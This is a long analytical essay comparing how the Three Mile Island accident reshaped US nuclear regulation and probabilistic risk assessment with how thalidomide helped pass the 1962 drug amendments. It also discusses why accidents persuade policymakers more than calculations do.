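Regulators responded less fully to some of the Kemeny Commission's other recommendations. The commission wanted regional stocks of potassium iodide, which protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine, for the general public as well as for workers. Ten years later, the summary of the NRC's review mentioned such drugs only for emergency workers at the plants. The commission also wanted new plants built in remote areas, but this mattered little once utilities stopped ordering them.

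### Who checked that it happened?

GAO (1985) audited the NRC's and the utilities' progress on the Action Plan six years after the accident. It recommended that the NRC's chairman give Congress a single report accounting for each of the 176 items. The chairman submitted it on 23 January 1987, eighteen months after the audit. WASH-1400 had led to no comparable list of tasks, so nobody could have audited the response to it this way.

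Completing an item did not necessarily make a plant safer. In its ten-year review, the NRC concluded that there had been "noteworthy progress" in the margin of safety, but it was assessing its own performance. The review's summary does not measure how much of that progress came from any particular change.

### The industry's own inspectors

The utilities had a strong reason to act before the government forced them to, because another accident at any plant could have closed every plant. In December 1979 they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in Atlanta. INPO sends teams of experienced staff from other companies to inspect each plant and reports the results privately to the plant's management. The industry's insurer made membership a condition of cover, so a utility could not easily ignore INPO.

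INPO changed industry practice without a statute or a government rule. It also took on work that a regulator might otherwise have done, such as accrediting training programmes, a process the NRC monitored. Outsiders find its effect hard to judge because its evaluations are confidential. But companies were franker with INPO's inspectors than with officials who could fine them, and that frankness was probably a large part of INPO's value.

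### Mostly existing powers

The NRC acted before the inquiries were complete. On 2 July 1979 it ordered Unit 1, the undamaged reactor next door, to stay shut indefinitely, and on 9 August it set up a licensing board to hold hearings on whether Unit 1 could restart safely. Both dates appear in *tmi chronology*, compiled by TMIA, a local group that campaigned against the plant. Unit 1 did not restart until 1985. The NRC also stopped issuing new operating licences for most of a year.

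These changes were possible because every reactor needed a federal licence and the NRC could attach conditions to it. The agency required most of the changes in the Action Plan through orders, letters to licence holders and rules, under authority inherited from the AEC. Congress passed no major new law on reactor safety, but the NRC's 1980 authorisation act required the agency to set standards for emergency plans and raised the maximum fine for a violation from $5,000 to $100,000.

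These existing powers made a quick response much easier, because a regulator with a licensing system, technical staff and resident inspectors can impose new requirements within months of an accident. Without such a regulator, advocates of new rules would first have needed a majority in Congress.

### What WASH-1400 had foreseen

WASH-1400 had warned that a small loss of coolant could lead to core damage, as happened at Three Mile Island. Bartel explains why small leaks had received too little attention. After a large pipe break, the pressure in the reactor collapses, and automatic systems can flood the core with large volumes of water at low pressure. After a small break, the pressure stays high. Cooling then depends on pumps that deliver less water at higher pressure, and operators have more time to intervene, which can help or do harm.

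The study had also predicted that most core damage would do little harm outside the plant, and this accident did little. But its analysis of the Surry plant did not include the sequence that occurred at Three Mile Island, in which operators misread a gauge and turned off pumps they needed. Even a complete study of Surry would not have applied directly to Three Mile Island, because Surry's reactor came from Westinghouse and Three Mile Island's came from Babcock & Wilcox, whose steam generators had a different design.

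The accident was evidence that the study's estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years was too low. By March 1979 large American reactors had run for perhaps 350 reactor-years. If the estimate was right, the chance of having seen a core melt by then was less than 2%. If the true rate was one in 1,000, the chance was about 30%. Someone who considered the two rates equally likely before the accident should have considered the higher rate about 17 times as likely afterwards. However, a single accident at one make of reactor cannot settle what the true rate was.

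Even so, the accident renewed interest in PRA. Engineers deciding what to fix need to know which failures matter most, and the study had been right about small leaks and human error. Both inquiries recommended that the NRC use PRA more, the Special Inquiry Group more strongly than the Kemeny Commission. GAO's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (1985), a report separate from the audit of the Action Plan, says that both inquiries considered PRA the best available guide to how serious accidents could happen and how to prevent them. It adds that the NRC had made no significant use of PRA before the accident.

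Saul Levine, by then the NRC's head of research, already wanted to fill the gaps that critics had found in WASH-1400. Bartel writes that the accident prompted most of the new studies, which began about two months after the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the report. They covered earthquakes, fires and human reliability, all areas in which the review led by Harold Lewis had found the report weak.

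### From revival to routine

Analysts completed at least 18 more PRAs of nuclear plants between 1975 and 1983, by GAO's count. A full study of one plant could cost a utility several million dollars and take two years, and the NRC's reviews of four major studies took from nine to more than 18 months each. But the studies found faults. One utility learned that the failure of either of two electrical relays would disable an emergency power system, told the NRC, and quickly corrected the problem.

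GAO thought the NRC was making reasonable use of probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), but warned it against basing decisions solely or mainly on the final risk figure. A PRA might leave out an important accident sequence, and data on human behaviour and severe accidents were still poor. In 1983 the NRC began a three-year, $25 million research programme to reduce the uncertainties, though experts told GAO that some might never go away.

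The industry also saw that PRA could be useful for resisting regulation. In 1981 it launched a research programme on severe accidents to try to prevent new rules about them. By 1984 the programme had concluded that such accidents were extremely unlikely and would release much less radioactive material than earlier studies had calculated. This conclusion may well have been correct, but it also suited the industry. NRC staff had similarly used WASH-1400 in the 1970s to support leaving requirements as they were.

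In 1986 the NRC adopted safety goals, its first statement of how much risk from a reactor was acceptable. For people living near a plant, the risk of being killed promptly by a reactor accident should not exceed a thousandth of their risk from all other accidents. Two years later the agency asked utilities to search every plant for weaknesses, and they generally did so with a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA). In 1990 the NRC published a study of five plants, using more than 15 years of additional data. Its results were similar to those of WASH-1400 but somewhat more favourable to the plants.

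The NRC had no general policy on PRA until August 1995, when it declared that it should increase its use of PRA "in all regulatory matters" as far as the state of the art allowed. PRA was to complement the older approach, which relied on design-basis accidents and several layers of protection. According to *The evolution of the U.S. nuclear regulatory process* (2018), the NRC had used PRA where it seemed necessary or useful before the policy, and expanded its use much more widely afterward.

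Guidance from 1998 lets a utility use PRA to justify a change to its licence. An increase in the chance of core damage of less than one in a million per reactor-year generally counts as very small. Since 2000 the NRC has also graded inspection findings by how much each raises the estimated risk. The older rules are still in place, though. In 2012 a task force proposed that the NRC formally adopt a framework based on managing risk, but as of 2016 the agency had not acted on the proposal.

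The accident probably explains why work on probabilistic risk assessment expanded so suddenly in 1979 and 1980. It explains the NRC's 1995 policy statement, sixteen years later, only indirectly, because by then the NRC had trained staff, better data and dozens of completed studies, and could judge the method on its record.

### What was already under way

Orders for nuclear reactors in the United States fell sharply before the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, so the figures do not support the common claim that the accident ended the construction of nuclear plants there. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 and only two in 1978, and they later cancelled almost every order placed after 1973. Demand for electricity grew more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, while high interest rates and long delays made large plants very expensive.

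Manufacturers had also partly created the earlier boom by selling plants at a loss. Walker recounts that General Electric agreed in 1963 to build the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million, expecting to lose money but hoping to create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and the two companies lost hundreds of millions of dollars before they stopped. The decline in orders had already begun before the accident, which added to the costs and delays of plants under construction and made new orders even less likely.

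Opposition to nuclear power had also been growing throughout the 1970s, and safety requirements had already increased with it. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near accident at a Californian reactor, opened in more than 600 cinemas on 16 March 1979, twelve days before the accident at Three Mile Island. Walker thinks the accident increased the film's impact, and the film presumably increased the accident's impact as well. An identical malfunction in 1965, when few Americans worried about nuclear power, might have attracted much less attention.

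The main changes to regulation had different starting points, so the accident explains more about some of them than about others.

| Change | Position before the accident | What the accident probably explains |
|---|---|---|
| Operator training and control rooms | WASH-1400 had identified human error as important, but the NRC gave it low priority | The date and most of the content |
| Emergency planning zones | A federal task force had proposed the distances in December 1978 | The date and the binding force |
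| Resident inspectors at every site | The NRC had begun placing inspectors at plants in 1978 | The speed |
| Use of PRA | The NRC supported the method but rarely relied on it | The sudden expansion |
| Shift of NRC staff from construction to operation | Orders for new plants had almost stopped | Very little |

The evidence that the accident triggered regulation is strongest for training and control rooms. The new requirements came within about two years and addressed the mistakes made that morning, and even the light that had misled the operators. There is little sign that the NRC was about to rewrite its training rules before the accident, although its own study had included the finding about human error since 1975. It might still have acted without the accident, since Lewis and colleagues had criticised its neglect of human error only six months earlier.

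## How did thalidomide turn a stalled drug bill into the 1962 law?

The NRC could impose most of the changes that followed Three Mile Island without a new statute. In 1962 the FDA could refuse a new drug as unsafe, but only Congress could make every manufacturer prove that its drugs worked. A bill to require this had been in the Senate since April 1961.

### Hearings about prices

Senator Estes Kefauver of Tennessee chaired the Senate's antitrust subcommittee, so he approached the drug industry through its prices. According to AIHP, an institute for the history of pharmacy, he had already found what he called "administered pricing" in other industries and was convinced that drug makers were guilty of it too. He held his first drug hearing on 7 December 1959. In the Senate debate on his bill, printed in the Congressional Record (1962), he said of prescription drugs that "he who orders does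 not buy and he who buys does not order", meaning that patients could not shop around because the doctor chose the brand they paid for.

Efficacy came up almost by accident, when a former drug company executive complaining about misleading advertisements remarked that some of the products did not work at all. FDA historian John Swann tells this story in an FDA interview, *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*. As an example of misleading advertising, he says an advertisement for nitroglycerin tablets might cite a favourable journal article about a completely different form of the drug.

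The hearings also exposed a scandal inside the FDA. In May 1960 the subcommittee found that Henry Welch, who ran the agency's antibiotics section, had received about $280,000 from a magazine he half owned. Much of that covered printing costs, but the money came from drug companies he was supposed to regulate, which had paid for article reprints. Welch resigned, but Congress still passed no law.

Kefauver introduced his bill on 12 April 1961. It would have required manufacturers to prove that their drugs worked, obtain a federal licence for their factories and license their patents to competitors. He later pointed out that makers of hog drugs, unlike makers of human medicines, had been required since 1913 to show that their products worked.

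The American Medical Association supported no part of the bill. The manufacturers had opposed every proposal during the investigation, but by the time they testified on the bill they accepted about three quarters of its provisions, by Kefauver's estimate. In March 1962 the subcommittee approved a revised version by five votes to three, along party lines. On 10 April President Kennedy wrote to James Eastland, chairman of the full Judiciary Committee, to support most of the bill, including the provisions on effectiveness. Eastland's committee then spent many weeks on it in closed session and removed all three patent sections, which were Kefauver's main measure against high prices.

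### Frances Kelsey's review

In September 1960, during the hearings, the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States under the name Kevadon. The German company Chemie Grünenthal had introduced the drug as a sedative in the late 1950s. It seemed almost impossible to overdose on, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. The FDA assigned the application to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist who had joined about a month earlier. Her supervisors thought a sleeping pill would be an easy first review.

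Under the 1938 law, Merrell could start selling thalidomide if the FDA did not act within sixty days. The agency could well have missed that deadline, because it had only seven full-time and four part-time reviewers for all new drugs, according to *Frances Oldham Kelsey*, an account by the Washington public broadcaster WETA.

Kelsey worked with a chemist, Lee Geismar, and a pharmacologist, Jiro Oyama. Geismar noticed gaps in the description of the drug's composition. Oyama doubted that the laboratory animals had absorbed it properly, in which case their good health proved very little. Kelsey thought the doctors' reports read like testimonials, and there were no data on long-term use. She told Merrell that the application was incomplete, rather than rejecting it, and asked for better evidence. She did so again each time the sixty days ran out.

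Early in 1961 Kelsey read a letter in the *British Medical Journal* about patients who had taken thalidomide for a long time and developed peripheral neuritis, a painful and sometimes permanent tingling in the hands and feet. Merrell had not mentioned it. In earlier research she had seen that drugs could affect pregnant rabbits and their fetuses differently from other rabbits, so she also asked for evidence that thalidomide was safe in pregnancy. The company had done no long studies of this and did not want to pay for one. Its representatives telephoned, visited and complained to her superiors, who backed her.

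Kelsey had found a gap in the evidence, and the law let her make the company wait until it filled the gap. She did not predict the birth defects. She later said her team's objections were "really on theoretical grounds", and the drug's withdrawal in Europe surprised her. Critics of WASH-1400 could also find gaps in the study's evidence, but had no comparable power over a reactor already running.

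*Two Thalidomide Disasters* (Hooper and Henderson, 2024), an article critical of the FDA, gives a less flattering explanation for the delay. It reports a former colleague's claim that Kelsey had lost part of Merrell's application and kept asking for more material to avoid admitting it. The claim is second-hand, and it places her at a drug company after her FDA career, whereas WETA reports that she worked at the agency until she was 90. It also doesn't explain why two other reviewers found faults in the application. Hooper and Henderson have better support for saying that the FDA never formally rejected thalidomide and did not discover that it caused birth defects.

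### The link to birth defects

Doctors in Germany and Australia first linked thalidomide to birth defects. Doctors in several countries had been seeing babies with phocomelia, a very rare condition in which the long bones of the limbs are short or missing, so that hands may grow directly from the shoulders. Widukind Lenz, a German paediatrician, sent questionnaires to the parents. At first about a fifth of the mothers reported taking thalidomide. When he asked about the drug by name, half did, as Tantibanchachai recounts in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*. Many had considered it a harmless sleeping pill not worth mentioning.

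Lenz warned Grünenthal on 15 November 1961 and announced his suspicion at a medical meeting five days later. William McBride, an Australian obstetrician, had independently reached the same conclusion. Grünenthal took the drug off the German market that month, and Merrell withdrew its American application in March 1962. Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?* describes a much earlier sign that nobody understood. A Grünenthal employee had taken samples home to his pregnant wife, and their daughter was born without ears on Christmas Day 1956.

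Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide according to Tantibanchachai, and 8,000 to 10,000 according to Swann, who adds an unknown number of stillbirths. In the United States, Merrell had told the FDA that about 50 doctors were testing the drug, but it had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients. Tantibanchachai writes that at least 207 of these patients were pregnant, and Swann puts the number above 600. Many of the doctors kept poor records because the company had told them not to bother much with them.

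The FDA counted 17 affected births in the United States. About ten followed from this distribution, and in about seven cases the parents had brought the drug from abroad. The country had fewer than one in 500 of the world's known cases. For most Americans thalidomide was a near miss, and Kefauver called it a "near calamity" when he presented his bill.

### Eight months of little attention

The American public hardly noticed any of this at first. Helen Taussig, a children's heart specialist at Johns Hopkins University, went to Germany to see the affected babies and came back with photographs. In April 1962 she described what she had seen to Kelsey and a colleague, and later to Congress. *The New York Times* and the Associated Press ran a couple of reports, but according to Swann, the matter ended there. By the summer most Americans still knew nothing about thalidomide, although thousands were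 taking it, according to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*.

Kefauver and his staff knew about Kelsey's part in the story. With their bill struggling, they decided to have his subcommittee pass the details to Morton Mintz, a reporter at *The Washington Post*, who confirmed them with the FDA. *Reputation and Power* (2010), the political scientist Daniel Carpenter's history of the agency, which a former FDA employee reviews in Asterisk, calls this "a carefully timed leak designed to influence the passage of impending legislation".

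Kriplen says only, in *The Heroine of the FDA*, that a member of Kefauver's staff "supposedly" leaked the story. But Swann, who had no obvious reason to take credit from Kelsey or the press, agrees with Carpenter that the leak came from the senator's office.

The facts about the drug had been available since November, and the leak mainly changed how they were told. It turned a foreign medical disaster into a story about an American official who had stood up to a drug company, and put that story on the front page while a bill was waiting. The news had faded in the spring and might have faded again in July without somebody who had a use for it, so it is hard to describe thalidomide as an outside shock to Congress.

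Carpenter gives most of the credit for American drug policy to the FDA and its allies in Congress, who shaped how the public understood both thalidomide and the sulfanilamide deaths of 1937. He rejects the view that catastrophes produced the policy. There is good evidence that the agency was already moving towards judging efficacy. It had helped draft the reform legislation. Swann says that in some cases before 1962 its reviewers had decided that a drug could not be safe unless it was effective, although the law did not explicitly tell them to consider efficacy. In May 1962, two months before the *Post* story, Representative Oren Harris introduced a House bill on the FDA's recommendation, with many provisions similar to Kefauver's.

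This explains very well why a detailed proposal existed in July 1962, but less well why Congress passed it that autumn, since the same allies had been pressing for reform for more than two years. The leak suggests that Kefauver's staff did not expect to win without help.

### From a weakened bill to a unanimous vote

Eastland's committee sent its weakened bill to the full Senate on 19 July, four days after the *Post* story. The committee had done nearly all its work before the story ran, so this version roughly shows what the Senate might have passed without thalidomide.

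In early August Kennedy warned Americans at a press conference that they might have thalidomide in their medicine cabinets, and he sent Eastland seven amendments to strengthen the bill. The committee began meeting to discuss them on 6 August. Kennedy gave Kelsey a medal at the White House that month. On 20 August, a month after the previous version, the committee voted unanimously for a stronger text, and Eastland told the Senate that the "tragic thalidomide episode" had led to the review.

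The two texts are the best evidence that thalidomide was a trigger, because the same committee considered the same bill twice within five weeks and little changed in between except the publicity. Hooper and Henderson exaggerate when they write that Kennedy went just as quickly from opposing the bill to calling it too weak. The White House had not supported Kefauver's early proposals, but Kennedy asked Congress in a letter of 10 April to pass the bill during that session.

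On 23 August Kefauver tried to win back some of what he had lost on prices. If a manufacturer sold a drug to druggists for more than five times the cost of production and research, his amendment would have required the patent holder, after three years, to let qualified competitors make it for an 8 percent royalty. The Senate rejected this amendment but accepted another of his, on animal testing, and then passed the bill unanimously (*The New York Times*, *SENATE APPROVES DRUG SAFETY BILL; VOTE UNANIMOUS*).

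Thalidomide gave Kefauver much more influence over drug safety but almost none over drug prices, which were the reason he had started the investigation. An event can evidently strengthen the parts of a bill that relate to it without strengthening the rest.

Final passage is usually dated to 2 October, including by the FDA, but Voteview's roll-call record, *Key Vote 87th Congress > House > Vote 226*, shows that the House approved the final text 347 to 0 on 4 October. Kennedy signed the bill on 10 October. Time's *Medicine*, a news report from the following week, credited the law to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation.

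That judgment is fair about the date. Kefauver's colleagues had already heard about drugs that harmed Americans. The committee's July report listed medicines that the FDA had allowed onto the market and companies later had to withdraw, some because they caused cataracts, blood disorders, kidney disease or death. These drugs had injured people in the United States but drew far less reaction than thalidomide, which had injured very few people there. The deformed limbs of newborn babies were memorable and easy to photograph, and a reader could blame them on one pill.

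### What the law required

The central change was the efficacy requirement. The *Drug Amendments of 1962* required the FDA to refuse any new drug that lacked "substantial evidence" that it would do what its label claimed. The law defined this as evidence from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" by qualified experts, and the FDA later interpreted the phrase to mean randomised trials with a comparison group. According to Eastland, a manufacturer did not have to persuade most experts because majorities had often wrongly condemned new drugs at first. The committee therefore asked for good evidence but left room for disagreement about what it showed.

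The law also ended automatic approval. A company could not sell a new drug until the FDA approved it, and the agency had 180 days to approve an application or offer the company a hearing.

The Senate debate shows whether most provisions date from before or after the *Post* story, because Eastland went through the committee's bill section by section and often mentioned whether the August amendments had changed a section.

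| Provision | Origin |
|---|---|
| Proof that a new drug works | Kefauver's proposals; Kennedy supported it in April 1962 |
| Side effects stated in advertisements for prescription drugs | Kefauver's proposals; Kennedy supported it in April 1962 |
| Companies' reports to the FDA on experience with their drugs | Kennedy requested it in April; in the July bill, unchanged in August |
| Simpler official names for drugs | In the July bill, unchanged in August |
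| Registration of drug factories, with an inspection every two years | In the July bill, with minor changes in August |
| Good manufacturing practice | In the July bill, much stronger after August |
| FDA approval before any sale | In a section that the committee revised in August; the debate does not separate old wording from new |
| Immediate suspension of a drug that endangers the public | Earlier history unclear; Kefauver used thalidomide to justify it |
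| Animal tests before tests on people | Kefauver's amendment of 23 August, because of thalidomide |
| Consent of patients in drug trials, and supervision by named investigators | Not in Eastland's summary of 23 August, so probably a late addition because of thalidomide |

Two of the late additions were weaker than they sound. The law allowed but did not require the FDA to demand animal tests. Doctors had to tell patients that a drug was experimental and get their consent, unless they judged that this was not feasible or was against the patient's interests, an exception that could have covered a great many patients in 1962.

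Judging by the table, thalidomide is probably why the whole law passed when it did. It also explains the content of the testing rules and, in part, the stronger controls on manufacturing. It does not explain the content of the efficacy requirement, which Kefauver had proposed seven months before Lenz's warning.

### Did the law fit the disaster?

Thalidomide was an effective sedative but an unsafe one, and the FDA had been able to refuse unsafe drugs since 1938. Hooper and Henderson base much of their case on these facts. They argue that an opportunistic senator used the disaster to pass a bill that had almost nothing to do with it, and that the mistake has harmed the country ever since.

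They are right about the efficacy requirement alone, since testing whether thalidomide helped people to sleep would not have kept it off the market. But the rules on drug trials match what happened in the United States quite closely. Most of the American cases came from Merrell's distribution of samples, which the company called research. After 1962 the FDA could require a company to submit animal tests before giving a drug to patients, and to get each doctor's signed agreement to supervise those patients personally and not pass the drug on. The company also had to keep records that the agency could inspect. Merrell would have found it very hard to hand out 2.5 million tablets under those conditions.

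The end of automatic approval also fits. In 1960 and 1961 Kelsey had to find new grounds for delay every sixty days, and a tired or less confident reviewer might have let the deadline pass. After the 1962 law, a drug could no longer go on the market just because a reviewer had not objected in time.

The FDA may not have needed Congress for all of this. Eastland told the Senate that the agency could already attach conditions to the use of experimental drugs and had recently issued new regulations on the subject. The committee put the authority to demand records and reports into the bill anyway, because Kennedy had asked for it in April. The FDA might therefore have issued some of the best-fitting rules in 1962 or 1963 without a statute, as the NRC did with most of its rules after Three Mile Island.

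William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, two drug researchers quoted by Hooper and Henderson, think the new rules would not have caught thalidomide before it reached the market. The strain of rodent that would have shown the damage was not in common use, and trials of the usual size might have been too small to reveal it in newborn babies. But Kefauver told the Senate that tests on rabbits would have exposed the danger and prevented the catastrophe. Both could be right, since rabbits are not rodents, and the answer depends on which animals the FDA would have asked companies to use. Before the disaster, few companies tested drugs on pregnant animals of any kind. The disaster, rather than the statute, would have taught a reviewer to ask for such tests.

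Delay protected Americans from thalidomide. While Kelsey waited for better data, the drug's harm became clear in patients in other countries. Hooper and Henderson compare those patients to canaries in a coal mine, and they have a point. A regulator that waits long enough will always avoid some harm, but it will also keep useful drugs from people who need them, and if every country waited, there would be no patients elsewhere to learn from.

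The FDA's defenders also dispute the premise that efficacy and safety are separate. Almost every drug can injure somebody, so whether a risk is acceptable depends on how much the drug helps the patient. An FDA history of food and drug law states the general principle that no drug is truly safe unless it is also effective. The principle is sound, and the agency had applied it in individual cases before 1962. But it is better as a justification for requiring efficacy than as an explanation of why the 1962 law did so, since Kefauver's hearings had arrived at that requirement by examining dishonest advertising.

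### How many drugs did it cost?

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known estimate of the law's effect on new drugs in 1973. He found that after 1962 companies introduced 61 percent fewer new chemical entities, meaning drugs with an active ingredient that nobody had sold before, than he would have expected from earlier trends. On his figures, companies introduced an average of 42 such drugs a year from 1951 to 1962 and 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. If the earlier average had continued, American patients would have had about 200 more new drugs over those last eight years.

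The average number of new drugs per year rose slightly from 39 in the early 1950s to 44 in the four years up to the 1962 law, then suddenly fell to 17. Tantibanchachai gives similar figures from a different count, with an average of 46.2 approvals a year before the amendments and 15.7 in the decade after.

How much of the decline was a loss is less clear. Some of the missing drugs would not have worked, and the law was meant to keep those off the market. Peltzman concluded that the law had acted more like an arbitrary quota, removing good drugs along with bad ones. Hooper and Henderson go further and suggest that patients may now have about 60 percent fewer *good* new drugs. That figure holds only if the law stopped effective and ineffective drugs in equal proportion, but an efficacy test that works at all should stop a larger share of the ineffective ones.

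Comparisons of the years before and after 1962 are also difficult because the law and the thalidomide scare arrived together. Companies had just watched a competitor's sleeping pill maim thousands of children, and FDA reviewers had seen Kelsey become a national heroine for refusing to approve it. Both groups would probably have become more cautious even under the old law, so some of the fall in new drugs was due to the disaster itself.

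Hooper and Henderson also give figures for the average cost of developing an approved drug, including the money spent on failures. In 2013 dollars, this cost rose from $179 million in the 1970s to $2.56 billion in the 2000s and early 2010s, more than doubling about every decade. They attribute part of the fall in new drugs to this increase, and the increase to the 1962 law. However, the series begins several years after the law, so it cannot show how much the law added. The statutory test for efficacy also stayed much the same while costs rose about fourteenfold. The FDA demanded more over that time and trials became larger, but improving on existing drugs also became harder.

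Hooper and Henderson's most radical argument is that the government does not need to certify efficacy, because doctors find out whether a drug suits a patient by prescribing it. More than one in five outpatient prescriptions in the United States is for a use the FDA has not approved, and some valuable treatments began this way. But the two concede that when a patient gets better, nobody can be sure the drug was the reason. Doctors had the same problem in the 1950s, and it let companies sell drugs that did nothing. A controlled trial solves it by comparing patients who took the drug with similar patients who did not.

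The law's effect on older drugs is the strongest evidence that this mattered. For two years, the amendments protected the existing claims of drugs that the FDA had already cleared. After that, the FDA could withdraw a drug if new information, taken together with the old, left no substantial evidence that it was effective. Drugs already on sale that had never needed an application kept their existing claims. The agency then reviewed the drugs it had cleared between 1938 and 1962. By the FDA's account, companies took thousands of prescription products off the market or had to change their labels.

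That total includes products with safety problems and counts a corrected label the same as a withdrawal, so it cannot be used to work out how many drugs were worthless. It does show that doctors and patients had not weeded out worthless drugs through experience, in some cases over more than twenty years. Peltzman's count of new drugs does not include the benefit of removing them, and the FDA's count of old drugs omits medicines that companies never developed. A 1977 essay in the Cato Institute's archive describes the "exceedingly chilly reception" policymakers gave to attempts to weigh that benefit against the loss of new medicines. Patients who took a useless drug or were injured by one could be found and counted, but nobody could identify the patients who would have benefited from a drug that did not exist.

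## Why does an accident persuade where a calculation does not?

Peltzman's missing drugs and WASH-1400's core melts existed only in calculations, and policymakers did little about either. They did act after the Three Mile Island accident, which caused no proven deaths, and after thalidomide caused birth defects, mostly abroad. An accident may persuade people because it is better evidence than a calculation, because it is easier to picture, or because it changes what officials stand to lose by doing nothing. All three explanations could be true, but they imply that different events would lead to new rules, so the two cases can provide evidence against them.

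### One accident in 400 reactor-years

Suppose two engineers in early 1979 disagree about how often American reactors will suffer core damage. One accepts WASH-1400's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. The other thinks the rate is 1 in 1,000. They could argue for years about common-cause failures and tired operators without either persuading the other.

The Kemeny Commission (the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island) put American operating experience at more than 400 reactor-years. If core damage happens at random at a constant rate *r*, the chance of at least one such accident in *T* reactor-years is 1 − e^(−rT). Over 400 reactor-years, the chance is about 2% at the first engineer's rate and 33% at the second's, so the accident still favours the higher rate by about 17 to 1.

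How much this should change someone's mind depends on what they believed before. Someone who had thought WASH-1400's figure ten times as likely as the higher one should now favour the higher one by about five to three. Someone who had thought it a hundred times as likely should still favour WASH-1400's figure, by six to one.

A clean record over the same period would have taught them much less, since it favours the lower rate by only about one and a half to one. The evidence from the accident also did not depend on anybody having drawn the right event tree. People could understand that a core had overheated even if they were unable to check the analysis in WASH-1400.

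The figure of 17 to 1 depends heavily on the rival rate, though. The table compares several rivals with WASH-1400's estimate.

| Rival rate per reactor-year | Chance of at least one accident in 400 reactor-years | Support for the rival from at least one accident | Support for the rival from exactly one accident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4% | 2 to 1 | 2 to 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 33% | 17 to 1 | 14 to 1 |
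| 1 in 400 | 63% | 32 to 1 | 19 to 1 |
| 1 in 100 | 98% | 50 to 1 | 4 to 1 |

The last column is the fairer one because it also takes into account that there was no second accident. In that column, no rival rate is favored over WASH-1400's estimate by more than 19 to 1. The rate that does reach 19 to 1 is the observed one, one accident in 400 reactor-years, which nobody would have proposed beforehand. The accident is also less surprising if WASH-1400's estimate had a wide margin of error. At five times the estimated rate, the chance of an accident in those 400 reactor-years was almost 10%.

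### Did the core melt?

WASH-1400's figure was for core melts, and for several years nobody knew whether Three Mile Island was one. In October 1979 the commission wrote that the damage would remain uncertain until someone could examine the core. It cited an NRC study that put the amount of liquefied fuel at between zero and a few tons, and an Argonne National Laboratory analysis that cast doubt on the mechanism. The NRC wrote its Action Plan before the question was settled. At the time, a defender of WASH-1400 could have argued that the accident did not count against it.

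The commission went further and treated the accident as a confirmation. It found that, based on WASH-1400, such an accident "should have been expected" in 400 reactor-years. It gave no arithmetic, but it was probably thinking of small leaks. At the study's rate of about one loss-of-coolant accident per 1,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one was about a third, which is weak support for saying one should have been expected. The chance of a leak that also wrecked the core was much smaller.

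The accident was therefore evidence against the study's total but in favour of its list of causes. This explains why, as Wellock observes, the accident restored WASH-1400's credibility even though WASH-1400 had rated such an event unlikely.

The accident also produced reassuring evidence, which the public largely ignored. Thomas Pigford, a member of the commission, argued in *Supplemental View by Thomas H. Pigford* that the plant's layers of protection had performed better than expected, and that the containment would have held even in a meltdown. Earlier official studies had assumed far larger releases from the fuel. Someone who responded only to the evidence would have raised their estimate of how often cores fail but lowered their estimate of the resulting harm.

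### What near misses could have shown

Core damage is rare, but plants had to report the more frequent failures that could lead to it. In 1978, Harold Lewis's group recommended that the NRC analyse such events with WASH-1400's methods, and the NRC ordered the work in June 1979. *Precursors to Potential Severe Core Damage Accidents* (Minarick and Kukielka, 1982) screened about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and identified 169 events that could have been a step towards severe core damage.

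For each event, they estimated the chance that the other failures needed for core damage would also have happened. In July 1982 Minarick explained one example to the NRC's commissioners, as recorded in the NRC's *Discussion of ORNL Report* (1982). The emergency diesel generators at Calvert Cliffs in Maryland had been out of action for 7.5 hours. A plant lost outside power about 0.041 times a year, so the chance of losing it during those hours was 0.041 × 7.5 ÷ 8,760, or about one in 28,000. Minarick then assumed a 50% chance that the crew could have restarted the generators in time, and followed the remaining branches of the event tree to core damage.

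Together the events implied between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years, at least thirty times WASH-1400's rate for core melts. Three Mile Island accounted for about half of this, but the near misses alone still suggest a rate of about one per 1,000 reactor-years. That would mean the evidence for the second engineer's case was in the NRC's files before the accident, although nobody had added it up.

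The estimate is shaky, however, and experts were still arguing about the rate three years after the accident. William Cottrell, whose centre at Oak Ridge produced the report, warned in the preface that the estimate could be too high by a factor of ten or a hundred, and that it might not differ significantly from WASH-1400's. The NRC later described the report as controversial. In *Board Notification (BN-82-75)*, Novak, an NRC licensing official, stressed that the report was not the agency's position and that changes the NRC had already required should deal with about 85% of the risk.

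The world's later accident record falls between the two engineers' estimates. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) counts three to five core-damage events in 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years, or one every 2,000 to 5,000 reactor-years. This figure combines different designs and decades, so it doesn't establish the American rate in 1979, but it suggests that the accident moved opinion in the right direction. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) reports that almost all statistical studies of past accidents have found that probabilistic risk assessment greatly underestimates the risk.

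Good evidence was not enough to change practice after a near miss at Davis-Besse in 1977. The relief valve stuck, and operators cut back the emergency pumps because they trusted the rising level in the pressuriser, as operators later did at Three Mile Island. The plant was running at only 9% power and came to no serious harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had built both reactors, wrote that at full power damage to the fuel would have been "quite possible, perhaps probable". Neither the company nor the NRC told other plants what their operators should do, although the incident was nearly as informative a warning about operators as Three Mile Island and would have been easy to act on.

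### Memorable examples and identifiable victims

Psychologists explain more simply why people ignore a memo but respond to a wrecked reactor. The *availability heuristic* is the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman (1973) introduced the idea in *Availability* and pointed out that the heuristic usually works, because common things are generally easier to recall. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall.

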